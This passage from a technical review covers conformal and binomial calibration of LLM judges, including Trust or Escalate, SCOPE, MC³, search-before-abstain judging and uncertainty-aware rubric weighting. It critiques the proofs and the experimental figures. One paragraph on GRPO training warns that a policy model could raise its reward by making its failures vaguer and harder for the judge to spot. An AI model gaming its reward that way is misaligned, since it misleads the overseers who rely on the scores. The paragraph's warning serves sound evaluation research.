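*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) sets the threshold so that the error rate stays within $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set. With $\delta = 0.10$, at least nine in ten calibration sets should give a threshold that keeps the error rate within $\alpha$.

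The confidence score comes from simulated annotators. A prompt shows the judge five examples of one person's preferences and asks it to predict that person's choice on a new pair. The method repeats this for five people and averages the probabilities. The answer with the higher average is the verdict, and the average is its confidence. These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers:

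| Confidence score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability, one prompt | 0.217 | 0.642 |
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 |
| Five prompts, examples with random labels | 0.113 | 0.705 |
| Five prompts, examples with majority labels | 0.106 | 0.718 |
| Five prompts, each with one person's labels | 0.095 | 0.723 |

Random labels achieved about four-fifths of the improvement, so most of it came from averaging over varied prompts, much as SPUQ does, rather than from imitating people. Real preferences mattered more on TL;DR, a set of summaries, where random labels raised AUROC only from 0.731 to 0.734, while individual labels raised it to 0.755.

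To choose the threshold, the user works down a list:

1. Fix a list of thresholds, strictest first, before looking at the labels.
2. At each threshold, count the accepted calibration verdicts, $m$, and the errors among them, $e$.
3. Find the largest error rate $r$ for which $e$ or fewer errors would still have a probability of at least $\delta$. This is the upper bound on the true error rate.
4. Continue while the bound is at most $\alpha$. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

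With no errors, the probability in step 3 is $(1-r)^m$. To certify an error rate of at most 10% with 90% confidence, the user needs $0.9^m \le 0.10$, which requires at least 22 accepted verdicts, since $0.9^{21} = 0.109$ and $0.9^{22} = 0.098$. The first threshold on the list must therefore accept at least 22 calibration verdicts, or the procedure stops without certifying anything. If one of the accepted verdicts is wrong, the minimum rises to 38.

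Trying many thresholds usually requires a stricter test at each one, because one of them may pass by luck. This procedure, called fixed-sequence testing, doesn't need stricter tests. It can end on a threshold whose true error rate is too high only if the earliest such threshold on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$. This holds even if error rates don't fall steadily as confidence rises. A confidence score that ranks verdicts badly lowers the acceptance rate but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

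The "escalate" part is a cascade in which a cheap judge evaluates every item, and the items on which it abstains go to a stronger judge with its own threshold. With three judges, each threshold gets a third of $\delta$, which raises the number of error-free verdicts required from 22 to 33 per judge. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the judges' error rates, so it stays within $\alpha$ if each of them does.

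Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, all now obsolete, on 1,000 random splits with 500 calibration items each. The table compares it with two simpler rules for GPT-4 Turbo alone:

| Data and target agreement | Rule | Accepted | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 90% | Confidence of at least 0.90 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| TL;DR, 90% | Calibrated, no safety margin | 57.7% | 47.5% |
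| TL;DR, 90% | Cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, 85% | Confidence of at least 0.85 | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, 85% | Calibrated, no safety margin | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Chatbot Arena, 85% | Cascade | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Calibrating without a margin missed the target in about half the splits, as expected when the threshold sits right at the limit. The cascade met the target in just over 90% of splits, with a similar acceptance rate.

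Whether the cascade saves money depends on the baseline. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 Turbo supplied only 17.5% of the cascade's accepted verdicts, and the paper reports about 40% lower costs than running GPT-4 with the same five prompts. But compared with one ordinary GPT-4 call per item, the five-prompt cascade cost 2.8 times as much. A cascade with one prompt per judge cost 0.66 times as much as that single call and still accepted 60.9% of items, so the extra prompts added little benefit.

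The judges tended to abstain on items where people disagreed more. In a separate annotation of 600 Chatbot Arena items, the majority answer received 90% of the human votes on accepted items and 82% on rejected ones. Passing a rejected item to one person may therefore produce a label that another person would dispute.

### SCOPE

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, replace the five prompts with two. The judge sees the pair in both orders, and the method averages the probabilities it gives to Answer A:

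$$\bar p = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_{\text{A first}} + p_{\text{A second}}), \qquad s = -\bar p \ln \bar p - (1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)$$

The uncertainty score $s$ is the entropy of the averaged preference, with a maximum of 0.69 when the judge is evenly split. In the jacket example, suppose the judge gives Answer A a probability of 0.90 when it comes first and 0.30 when it comes second. The average is 0.60, which gives an uncertainty of 0.67, whereas the first order alone would give 0.33. The verdict is still A, which is wrong, but the higher uncertainty makes it much more likely to go to a person.

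Entropy ranks verdicts in the same order as the distance of $\bar p$ from one half, so any gain comes from the averaging. In 12 combinations of judge and dataset, averaging raised AUROC over a single-order token probability by 0.001 to 0.073. On Skywork-Critic, a small model trained as a judge, it lowered AUROC on two of three datasets. Computing the score also requires token probabilities.

SCOPE then accepts as many verdicts as it can while keeping

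$$\frac{\text{errors} + 1}{\text{accepted}} \le \alpha$$

on the calibration set. The added 1 stands for the possibility that the next verdict is wrong. This margin is thinner than the one in Trust or Escalate, as the number of accepted calibration verdicts needed for a 10% limit shows:

| Errors among accepted verdicts | Trust or Escalate, 90% confidence | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 10 |
| 1 | 38 | 20 |
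| 2 | 52 | 30 |
| 5 | 91 | 60 |
| 10 | 152 | 110 |

SCOPE needs fewer because its target, an error rate of at most 10%, applies to the average over calibration sets, and any one set can lead to a higher rate. With Skywork-Critic on MT-Bench, the error rate averaged 9.8% but had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across splits, so a user could easily get a rate of 12%.

The main experiments used 2,000 items per dataset, half of them for calibration. These are the MT-Bench results with a 10% limit:

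| Judge | Error rate, all accepted | No safety margin: accepted (error rate) | SCOPE: accepted (error rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9% | 10.2% (11.6%) | 24.6% (9.7%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.8% | 56.6% (12.4%) | 50.4% (9.8%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.7% | 42.6% (10.3%) | 50.2% (9.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.5% | 39.6% (10.2%) | 54.3% (9.8%) |

SCOPE accepted 43% to 58% of verdicts on Chatbot Arena and 59% to 98% on RewardBench, where the judges make fewer errors. Its acceptance rates are higher than the no-margin baseline's because of its score, since the baseline used token probabilities from only one order. The threshold rule can't explain the difference, because the same rule without the added 1 would always accept at least as many verdicts.

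Badshah and colleagues also report that Trust or Escalate accepted only 17% to 23% of MT-Bench verdicts. But they left out its cascade, and they used a vote count over five prompts as its score instead of averaged probabilities. The vote count has only three possible values. With 500 accepted calibration verdicts, the binomial bound allows about 40 errors and SCOPE allows 49, so the two rules would probably accept similar numbers of verdicts if they used the same score.

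Wrong calibration labels can sharply lower the acceptance rate. Randomly flipping 5% of the labels cut Qwen2.5-32B's acceptance rate on MT-Bench from 51% to 23%, and flipping 10% cut it to 5%. With 10% of the labels flipped, even a perfect judge would appear to be wrong 10% of the time. A user whose raters often disagree should therefore set a looser limit on the error rate or collect several ratings per item.

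#### A gap in the proof

SCOPE's theorem states that, over all calibration sets, at most a share $\alpha$ of accepted verdicts are wrong, but this can't hold as stated. Suppose a judge guesses at random and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. In about one calibration set in a thousand, its ten most confident verdicts are all right, and SCOPE begins to accept verdicts. Half of those it then accepts are wrong. Since it accepts nothing with the other calibration sets, the error rate among accepted verdicts is 50%, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

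The faulty step assumes that the new item is still interchangeable with the calibration items after those items have determined the threshold. Standard conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction to errors other than a missed label, avoids this problem by requiring a loss that never rises as the threshold tightens. SCOPE's loss can rise or fall. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) warns that the standard method can fail arbitrarily badly with such losses.

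With a useful judge and hundreds of labels, the danger is probably small. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that with $m$ candidate thresholds and $n$ labels, the expected loss exceeds its limit by an amount of order $\sqrt{\log m / n}$. The average error rates in the SCOPE experiments also stayed within the limit when calibration and test items came from the same dataset. Users who need a firm guarantee can combine the two-order score with the binomial test from Trust or Escalate.

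### Two error rates that are easy to confuse

Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs, accepts 200 of its verdicts and gets 100 of those wrong. Only 10% of all pairs have an accepted wrong verdict, but half of the accepted verdicts are wrong. Call the 10% the joint error and the 50% the selective error. They are related by

$$\text{selective error} = \frac{\text{joint error}}{\text{acceptance rate}}$$

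Trust or Escalate limits the selective error, and SCOPE is designed to do the same. Standard conformal risk control instead limits the average loss over all items, which in this setting is the joint error. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) explains that limiting the joint error avoids the harder problem of dividing by an uncertain acceptance rate.

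*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) limits the joint error, which is the rate at which a verdict is both accepted and wrong. Its rule requires $(\text{errors}+1)/(n+1) \le \alpha$, where $n$ counts every calibration item, accepted or not. With 299 items and a 10% limit, the rule allows up to 29 errors no matter how few verdicts the judge accepts. SCOPE would allow 29 errors only if the judge accepted at least 300 verdicts.

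Their results show how far apart the two rates can be. The test data were 1,800 pairs of chatbot replies with human preferences, drawn from social chats (MSC), emotional-support conversations (ESConv) and English exam dialogues (DREAM). The last column divides the joint error by the acceptance rate:

| Confidence score | Data | Accepted | Joint error | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency across samples | MSC | 15.8% | 8.2% | 52% |
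| Token probability, one prompt | MSC | 34.6% | 10.3% | 30% |
| Vote over three prompts | MSC | 49.5% | 9.7% | 20% |
| Vote over three prompts | ESConv | 97.3% | 9.8% | 10% |

A user who read the first row as "at most 10% of accepted verdicts are wrong" would be relying on verdicts no more accurate than coin flips. Keeping the selective error within 10% at an acceptance rate of 20% requires a joint error of at most 2%.

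If people correctly label every pair the judge leaves to them, a 10% joint error means that about 10% of the finished labels are wrong. The joint error may therefore suit a team building a training set, but someone deciding whether to act on a single accepted verdict needs the selective error.

#### Combining several judges

Cheng and colleagues are mainly interested in panels of judges. The table shows that a majority vote with a shared threshold works well when one model answers under three different prompts and seeds. Different models are harder to combine because their confidence scores are on different scales. A threshold that suits one model may be so high for another that the second model always abstains.

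MC³ first finds a threshold for each judge separately. It then multiplies all the thresholds by one number $t$, which keeps their ratios fixed, and calibrates $t$ on the errors of the majority vote. On MSC, MC³ accepted 46.2% of pairs, compared with 36.4% for a vote with one shared threshold and 39.6% for averaged scores. Using the separate thresholds without the final calibration accepted 67.0%, but the joint error rose to 13.9%, above the 10% limit.

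The proof for MC³ assumes the ratios are fixed in advance, but the method estimates them from the same labels it later uses to calibrate $t$. Estimating the ratios on separate items would remove the problem.

### Searching the web before abstaining

A judge may be uncertain because it lacks a fact that it could look up. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, give such a judge a second attempt. The task is to decide whether an answer to a factual question is correct:

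1. The judge gives a verdict from memory. If its uncertainty is at most $t_1$, the system accepts the verdict.
2. Otherwise, the system searches the web for the question and adds the top three results to the prompt, and the judge decides again. If its uncertainty is now at most $t_2$, the system accepts the new verdict.
3. If not, the judge abstains.

The method limits the selective error over both kinds of accepted verdict, using the same binomial bound as Trust or Escalate. Among all pairs $(t_1, t_2)$ that satisfy the bound, it picks the one that accepts the most calibration verdicts. The next table gives acceptance rates for answers written by Qwen3-8B, with a 20% error limit and 95% confidence:

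| Questions | Judge | Memory only | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Qwen3-8B | 7% | 82% |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 85% |
| PopQA | Qwen3-4B | 4% | 100% |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-14B | 87% | 100% |

These gains depend on a loose error limit. With a 10% limit, Qwen3-8B accepted only 2% of verdicts on Natural Questions, even with search. Gains were also smaller when the answers came from a stronger model, Llama 3.1 70B, where the share of verdicts the same judge accepted on Natural Questions rose from 22% to 47% at the 20% limit. Another language model supplied the reference labels by comparing each answer with a known correct one, so the error limit applies to disagreement with that model's grading.

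Choosing thresholds to maximise acceptance can cause unnecessary searches. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B could have accepted more than 80% of verdicts from memory within the error limit, but with the chosen thresholds it accepted only 45% from memory and sent the rest to search. A user who pays for each search could choose a pair of thresholds that leads to slightly fewer accepted verdicts but far fewer searches.

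The proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. With 1,000 calibration items there may be a million pairs to try, and some will pass the test by luck. Fixed-sequence testing doesn't apply directly because pairs have no natural order from strict to lenient. Badshah and colleagues offer a stricter version that divides $\delta$ by the number of pairs. For a million pairs, this raises the number of accepted verdicts needed when none are wrong from 14 to 76, which is feasible with 1,000 labels. Even without the correction, average error rates stayed at or below the limit in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset.

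Search results also change over time. When the researchers repeated the searches for two datasets three months later, fewer than half of the top three pages were the same. The old thresholds still kept the average error rate within the limit, and the acceptance rate changed little.

### Choosing among more than two answers

Even a strong judge often fails to pick the answer people prefer from ten candidates. GPT-OSS-120B picked the human favourite from ten TL;DR summaries 58% of the time. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) split the choice into two stages in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*.

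The first stage is ordinary conformal prediction. The nonconformity score is the rank the judge gives the human favourite. If the threshold from the calibration set is $k$, the shortlist for a new item is the judge's top $k$ candidates. This shortlist contains the human favourite with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

In the second stage, the judge accepts its top choice only if the lead over the runner-up is large enough. Fixed-sequence testing sets the required lead using calibration items whose shortlist contains the human favourite, so that the error rate among these items is at most $\varepsilon$. This is intended to guarantee an agreement rate of at least $(1-\varepsilon)(1-\alpha)$ among accepted choices, which is 81% when $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ are both 10%.

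The combined guarantee requires the extra assumption that the shortlist misses the human favourite no more often on accepted items than on items in general. Conformal prediction doesn't ensure this. If the shortlist misses the human favourite on 10% of all items and the judge accepts 30% of them, up to a third of accepted choices could come from shortlists without the human favourite. Li and colleagues found that the assumption roughly held on their data.

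In tests with ten candidates and a target of 81% agreement with people, the two-stage method accepted 70% of GPT-OSS-120B's choices on TL;DR, and 89% of those matched people's choices. The single-stage method, which uses the same confidence score but no shortlist, accepted 56%, with 85% agreement. Li and colleagues report that, across judges, scores and datasets, the two-stage method met the target in 90% to 97% of splits and the single-stage method in 48% to 79%. They attribute the single-stage failures to confidence, which stops tracking accuracy as the number of candidates grows.

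That explanation is doubtful, because fixed-sequence testing remains valid even when confidence tracks accuracy poorly. Random variation in the test half could lower the success rate to about 80%, but not to 48%. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. For Llama 3 8B on TL;DR, single-stage agreement reportedly averaged 77% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, yet exceeded 81% in 54% of splits. With that average and standard deviation, agreement could exceed 81% in at most about 31% of splits, even allowing for rounding.

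The experiments are therefore weak evidence that the shortlist is necessary. A user with many candidates can apply the test from Trust or Escalate directly, counting every accepted choice that differs from the human favourite as an error. This limits the selective error without the extra assumption. The shortlist is still useful when the judge abstains, because a person then has to compare, for example, three answers instead of ten.

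## Calibrating perturbation results with conformal prediction

Perturbation and conformal prediction can make up for each other's main weakness. A rating that changes under paraphrasing deserves less trust, but the size of the change doesn't translate into an error rate. Conformal prediction controls an error rate, but when the nonconformity score is a plain residual, it gives unstable and stable ratings intervals of the same width. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that the coverage guarantee holds for any nonconformity score. A user can therefore include the disagreement among paraphrases in the score and calibrate as before.

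### Scaling an interval by the spread of ratings

For a judge that gives ratings, the general recipe is to divide each residual by the spread of the ratings across paraphrases:

1. Rate every calibration item with the original prompt and the same set of paraphrases. Calculate the average rating $\bar y_i$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_i$.
2. Calculate the nonconformity score $s_i = |y_i - \bar y_i| \,/\, \max(\sigma_i, \varepsilon)$, where $y_i$ is the human label and $\varepsilon$ is a small floor that prevents division by zero.
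3. Find the threshold $\hat q$ at the usual rank for split conformal prediction.
4. Give a new item the interval $\bar y \pm \hat q \max(\sigma, \varepsilon)$.

The earlier proof still holds, because the spread depends only on the judge's ratings and the same rule applies to every item. The user has to set the paraphrases and the floor before looking at the calibration labels.

Suppose the floor is 0.25 and the threshold comes out at 2.5. Three answers might then get these intervals:

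| Ratings from six prompts | Average | Spread used | Interval | Labels in the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 0.25 (floor) | 3.4 to 4.6 | 4 |
| 4, 4, 4, 3, 5, 4 | 4.0 | 0.58 | 2.6 to 5.4 | 3 to 5 |
| 2, 4, 3, 5, 4, 3 | 3.5 | 0.96 | 1.1 to 5.9 | 2 to 5 |

The middle row has the ratings for Answer A in the jacket example, and its interval still misses the human label of 2.

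Scaling works well if the spread grows in proportion to the judge's errors. Suppose the spread is 0.25 on easy answers and 1 on hard ones, and 90% of the errors are within 0.5 points on the easy answers and within 2 points on the hard ones. Both error bounds are twice the spread, so a threshold of 2 gives each group 90% coverage, with narrower intervals for the easy answers.

This scaling works poorly when the judge is consistently wrong. If the judge gives an answer the same rating six times and is two points off, the spread is zero, so the error is divided by the floor of 0.25 and the nonconformity score is 8. Once more than about 10% of the calibration items look like this, the threshold rises to at least 8. At a threshold of 8, the unanimous 4 in the table would get an interval from 2 to 6, and the other two answers would get the whole scale. A smaller floor makes this worse, because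 the same error would give a score of 200 with a floor of 0.01. A very large floor exceeds every spread, so all intervals have the same length again. It is sensible to choose the floor on separate labelled items and check that the scaled intervals are narrower than fixed ones at the same coverage.

One small practitioner test used this score. Towards Data Science's *DiffuJudge-AV* describes a tool for judges that grade answers about driving videos on a 1–5 scale. It collects 22 ratings per item under seven kinds of change, such as rubric paraphrases and different score labels, and combines them into an estimate and a spread. These are the results for a 90% target:

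| Judge | Test items | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, text only | 80 | 95% | 4.51 |
| Three open models, text only | 80 | 100% | 4.50 |
| Claude with three video frames | 20 | 100% | 3.50 |

The text-only intervals had an average width of 4.5, but an interval on a 1–5 scale can be at most 4 long, so the widths are probably counts of labels. If so, these intervals contained 4.5 of the five labels on average, and high coverage was almost guaranteed. The spread also predicted the size of the errors only weakly. The correlation was 0.26 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had the clearest relationship of the judges that saw the video. The reference labels came from a trained classifier instead of people, so the test provides little evidence of how well the judges agree with human raters.

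### Weighting the criteria of a rubric

A pass/fail criterion has no useful interval, but its verdicts can still be more or less stable. The usual rubric score is the share of criteria that an answer passes, so a doubtful pass counts as much as a clear one. Pan and colleagues propose Uncertainty-aware Rubric Weighting (URW), which gives doubtful judgments less weight:

1. Ask the judge about each criterion with six paraphrased templates at temperature zero. The soft score $\hat v$ is the share of the six verdicts that are "pass".
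2. Do the same for $n$ calibration judgments with known labels, where $v^*$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The nonconformity score is $s_i = |\hat v_i - v_i^*|$.
3. For a new criterion, take the majority verdict $\tilde v$ and calculate its conformal p-value, which is the raw weight:

$$\tilde w = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge |\hat v - \tilde v|\}}{n+1}$$

4. Divide each raw weight by the sum of the weights for that answer. The answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it passes.

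The p-value is high if the new vote is at least as clear-cut as most of the calibration judgments. For example, a 5–1 vote has a nonconformity score of 1/6. If 30 of 99 calibration scores are at least 1/6, the vote's p-value is (1 + 30)/100 = 0.31. A unanimous vote scores 0, and all 99 calibration scores are at least 0, so its p-value is (1 + 99)/100 = 1.

The next table fills in one possible set of 99 judgments. The last column, which URW doesn't use, gives the p-value of the verdict that lost the vote.

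| Vote | Calibration judgments: right, wrong | Scores at or above this one | Weight | p-value of the losing verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–0 | 69, 5 | 99 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 5–1 | 12, 3 | 30 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 4–2 | 5, 2 | 18 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 3–3 | 3 ties | 13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Suppose an answer passes one criterion 6–0, passes another 5–1 and fails a third 0–6. Its score is 2/3, or 0.67, with equal weights. URW lowers the score to (1 + 0.31)/(1 + 0.31 + 1), or 0.57, because the less certain 5–1 pass has a weight of 0.31 instead of 1.

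The weights are not probabilities. In this calibration set, unanimous votes were right 93% of the time and 5–1 votes 80% of the time, but a 5–1 vote gets less than a third of the weight of a unanimous one. Six templates allow only four kinds of split, and a unanimous vote always gets a weight of 1, so the calibration labels determine only the other three weights.

Weighting also can't change the score of an answer that passes every criterion. The judge in the jacket example passed Answer A on all three criteria, so its score is 1 even if two of those votes were 4–2. Pan and colleagues motivate the method with two replies to a nervous job applicant. A wrong verdict on empathetic tone gives the curt reply 4/5 and the warm one 3/5. If the other verdicts are unanimous, reducing the weight of the tone criterion moves both scores towards 3/4 but never puts the warm reply ahead. The majority vote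 on tone would have to change to reverse the preference.

#### The wording of the six templates

One researcher wrote each template and another checked it on 50 randomly chosen pairs of a response and a criterion. They dropped any template that seemed to change the meaning in more than two pairs. This check is more careful than those in many studies, but the surviving templates may still set different standards. In one, the judge is a "strict rubric verifier" and must fail a response that only partly satisfies the criterion. In three others, the judge only has to decide whether the response passes, complies or meets the criterion. Some split votes may therefore come from differences between the templates and not from the judge's uncertainty.

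#### What the theorem guarantees

Under exchangeability, URW's weights satisfy

$$P(\tilde w \le \alpha \text{ and } \tilde v = v^*) \le \alpha$$

for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At most 10% of judgments, for example, can be right and yet have a raw weight of 0.1 or less. The proof is short. If the majority verdict is right, its weight is the p-value of the true label. By the ranking argument behind split conformal prediction, that p-value is at most $\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$.

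The theorem limits low weights on correct judgments but not high weights on wrong ones, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge. Giving every judgment a raw weight of 1 would also satisfy it, so the theorem gives no reason to expect URW to be more accurate than equal weights. Whether URW is more accurate depends on whether split votes are wrong more often than unanimous ones.

A stable error gets full weight, so if the judge wrongly passes Answer A on criterion 2 (whether the customer gets credit and not money) under all six templates, that verdict has a weight of 1. More stable errors in the calibration set would raise the other weights but leave this one unchanged. If 15 of the 69 correct unanimous votes in the example had been wrong, unanimous votes would be right only 73% of the time and still have a weight of 1. The weight of a 5–1 vote would rise from 0.31 to 0.46, and that of a 3–3 vote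 from 0.14 to 0.29.

The p-value of the losing verdict does contain some information about stable errors. A conformal prediction set keeps every label whose p-value is above $\alpha$. With a 95% target, the set for a unanimous pass in the table would contain both "pass" and "fail", because the p-value of "fail" is 0.06. With a 90% target, it would contain only "pass". The calibration labels can show that unanimous votes are wrong too often for a given target, but not which votes are wrong.

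Methods that abstain when answers disagree similarly miss errors that all the answers share. In *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026) sample several answers to one prompt, score how much their meanings differ on a scale from 0 to 1, and use conformal calibration to set a cutoff above which the system abstains. In their toy example, nine of ten answers name Sydney as the capital of Australia and one correctly names Canberra. The uncertainty score is 0.55, just under the cutoff of 0.58, so the system would return "Sydney". An adjustment for poorly supported groups of answers raises the score to 0.62, and the system abstains. But the adjustment multiplies the odds $u/(1-u)$, where $u$ is the original score. If all ten answers had been "Sydney", $u$ would be 0 and the adjustment would leave it at 0, so the system would return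 "Sydney".

#### Accuracy on five benchmarks

Pan and colleagues tested URW on pairs of responses with a known human preference. The judge graded both responses against the same rubric, and the higher score won. A tie counted as half right. The table shows accuracy with equal weights and then with URW:

| Benchmark | Pairs | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Qwen 3.8 Max | GLM 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 1,147 | 78.0% → 80.2% | 79.1% → 81.9% | 80.3% → 81.8% |
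| ResearchQA | 169 | 63.3% → 69.8% | 60.9% → 69.2% | 63.0% → 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 387 | 72.9% → 79.2% | 74.4% → 78.6% | 73.1% → 75.7% |
| RewardBench, hard chats | 456 | 76.6% → 81.0% | 78.2% → 81.0% | 76.0% → 78.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 480 | 62.5% → 75.9% | 67.9% → 72.1% | 73.0% → 76.9% |

URW improved accuracy in all 15 comparisons, by 4.7 points on average. With smaller judges (8 to 32 billion parameters), it also beat equal weights in all 20 combinations of judge and benchmark. This consistency is unlikely to be chance, although some individual gains come from only a few pairs. For example, DeepSeek's 6.5-point gain on ResearchQA, a set of long scholarly answers, amounts to 11 pairs.

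URW's lead over other ways of using uncertainty was smaller. It beat the best alternative in each comparison by 0.8 to 4.1 points. The alternatives included drawing six verdicts from one template at a higher temperature and ignoring criteria that failed a conformal test. Another, Beta-Binomial weighting, is a weak baseline because it uses the estimated probability of a pass as the weight. A unanimous pass gets 0.875 and a unanimous fail only 0.125, so the method gives very little weight to the most certain failures.

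The paper doesn't test the simplest option, averaging the six vote shares for each criterion without weights. This needs no labels and would break many of the ties that equal weights produce when two responses pass the same number of criteria. If 20% of pairs are tied and a method breaks 70% of those ties correctly, accuracy rises by 4 points, close to URW's average gain. The paper doesn't report how many pairs were tied, so tie-breaking could account for a large part of URW's improvement.

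A good rubric matters much more than good weights. When rubrics written by a language model replaced the human ones on RubricBench, DeepSeek's accuracy with equal weights fell from 78.0% to 50.1%, no better than guessing. URW raised it to only 51.5%.

The calibration labels came from a separate collection of rubric judgments, so the benchmark items may not be exchangeable with the calibration items, and conformal prediction's coverage guarantee may not apply. The accuracy figures are direct measurements and don't depend on that guarantee.

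#### Which part of the method helps

The next table shows DeepSeek's accuracy with parts of the method removed:

| Verdicts | Weights | RubricBench | ResearchQA | RM-Bench | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template | Equal | 78.0% | 63.3% | 72.9% | 76.6% | 62.5% |
| Majority of six | Equal | 77.9% | 64.5% | 73.6% | 78.1% | 68.2% |
| One template | Calibrated | 79.1% | 64.8% | 75.8% | 79.7% | 71.6% |
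| Majority of six | Calibrated | 80.2% | 69.8% | 79.2% | 81.0% | 75.9% |

On ResearchQA, the majority vote alone adds 1.2 points and the calibrated weights alone add 1.5, but together they add 6.5. Pan and colleagues conclude that the two parts reinforce each other. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining them, because the "one template" row with calibrated weights takes those weights from a two-template vote. Moving from that row to the full method changes the verdicts and also increases the number of templates used to compute the weights from two to six.

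Calibrated weights helped more than majority voting with all three judges on all five benchmarks, but the ablation can't show whether the conformal step matters. Testing this would take a version with six templates and uncalibrated weights, for example 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0 for the four kinds of split. If that version did as well, users wouldn't need the 2,000 calibration labels.

The method's main running cost is model calls. Comparing two answers on seven criteria takes 84 calls instead of 14. Most of the gain came from the first few templates, so a user could probably save money by using only three.

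#### Using the weights in training

Pan and colleagues also used rubric scores as rewards in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. They trained two small models for 150 steps on 2,000 prompts. In every case, the best alternative was the conformal test that ignores uncertain criteria and uses a separate threshold for each level of agreement.

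| Model | Test | Equal weights | Best alternative | URW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Arena-Hard, win rate | 61.9% | 69.8% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | GPQA-Diamond, accuracy | 55.1% | 62.6% | 65.7% |
| GLM 4 9B | Arena-Hard, win rate | 30.0% | 42.4% | 48.7% |
| GLM 4 9B | GPQA-Diamond, accuracy | 33.3% | 43.4% | 50.0% |

These gains are much larger than the gains in pairwise accuracy, possibly because GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers with identical rewards. Equal weights produce many identical rewards. URW's finer scores separate them, and could do so even if its weights weren't especially accurate.

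The results need replication. The paper doesn't mention repeating any training run with a different random seed, and reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between runs. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so Qwen's lead of 3.1 points over the best alternative is about six questions. The paper also gives no scores for the models before training, so we can't tell how much URW helped and how much equal weights hurt.

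URW may reward vagueness, too. An answer with four clear passes and one clear fail scores 0.80. If the model rewrites the answer so that the judge passes the failed criterion under one of the six templates, the fail's weight drops to 0.31 and the score rises to 0.93. Sometimes the rewrite will be a real improvement, but the model also gains by making its failures harder to recognise. A longer training run should therefore include human checks of answers with many split votes.

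### Prediction sets from paraphrased questions

Xin and colleagues use paraphrases to compute the nonconformity score. They tested the method on multiple-choice questions with six options, two of which were "I don't know" and "None of the above". The correct option serves as the reference label, and the method returns a set of options that should contain it 90% of the time.

For each question, a language model writes six paraphrases. A small neural network, the proxy, reads the answering model's internal activations for each paraphrase and gives every option a probability. The base score of an option is 1 minus this probability. The method then combines the six base scores in one of three ways. The example uses three paraphrases that give an option probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05:

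| Score | How it combines the paraphrases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages the base scores 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Weighted | Gives more weight to paraphrases closer to the input question (here 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3) | 0.80 |
| Worst-case | Takes the highest base score | 0.95 |

The worst-case score is never lower than the other two, but this doesn't make its sets smaller, because the calibration scores are also maximums and the threshold rises too. In the tests, worst-case sets were about 5% to 15% larger than those from the mean and weighted scores, which gave nearly identical results. The mean is the simplest and seems a good default.

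#### Rewording only the new questions

Users may phrase their questions differently from the ones in the calibration set. The researchers therefore compared three settings:

| Setting | Calibration questions | New questions | Is the guarantee valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Original | Original | Yes |
| Fully reworded | Reworded | Reworded | Yes |
| Semi-reworded | Original | Reworded | Only under an extra condition |

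In the semi-reworded setting, the calibration scores come from paraphrases of original questions, but the new scores come from paraphrases of paraphrases. The two kinds of score are exchangeable if paraphrasing a second time makes no difference. Let $\mathcal T(\cdot \mid x)$ be the distribution of paraphrases of question $x$. The condition, called distributional closedness, is

$$\mathcal T(\cdot \mid x') = \mathcal T(\cdot \mid x)$$

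for almost every paraphrase $x'$ that $x$ can produce. Suppose "Can I still return this jacket?" becomes "Is it too late to send this jacket back?". A closed paraphraser would produce every possible wording with the same probability from either version.

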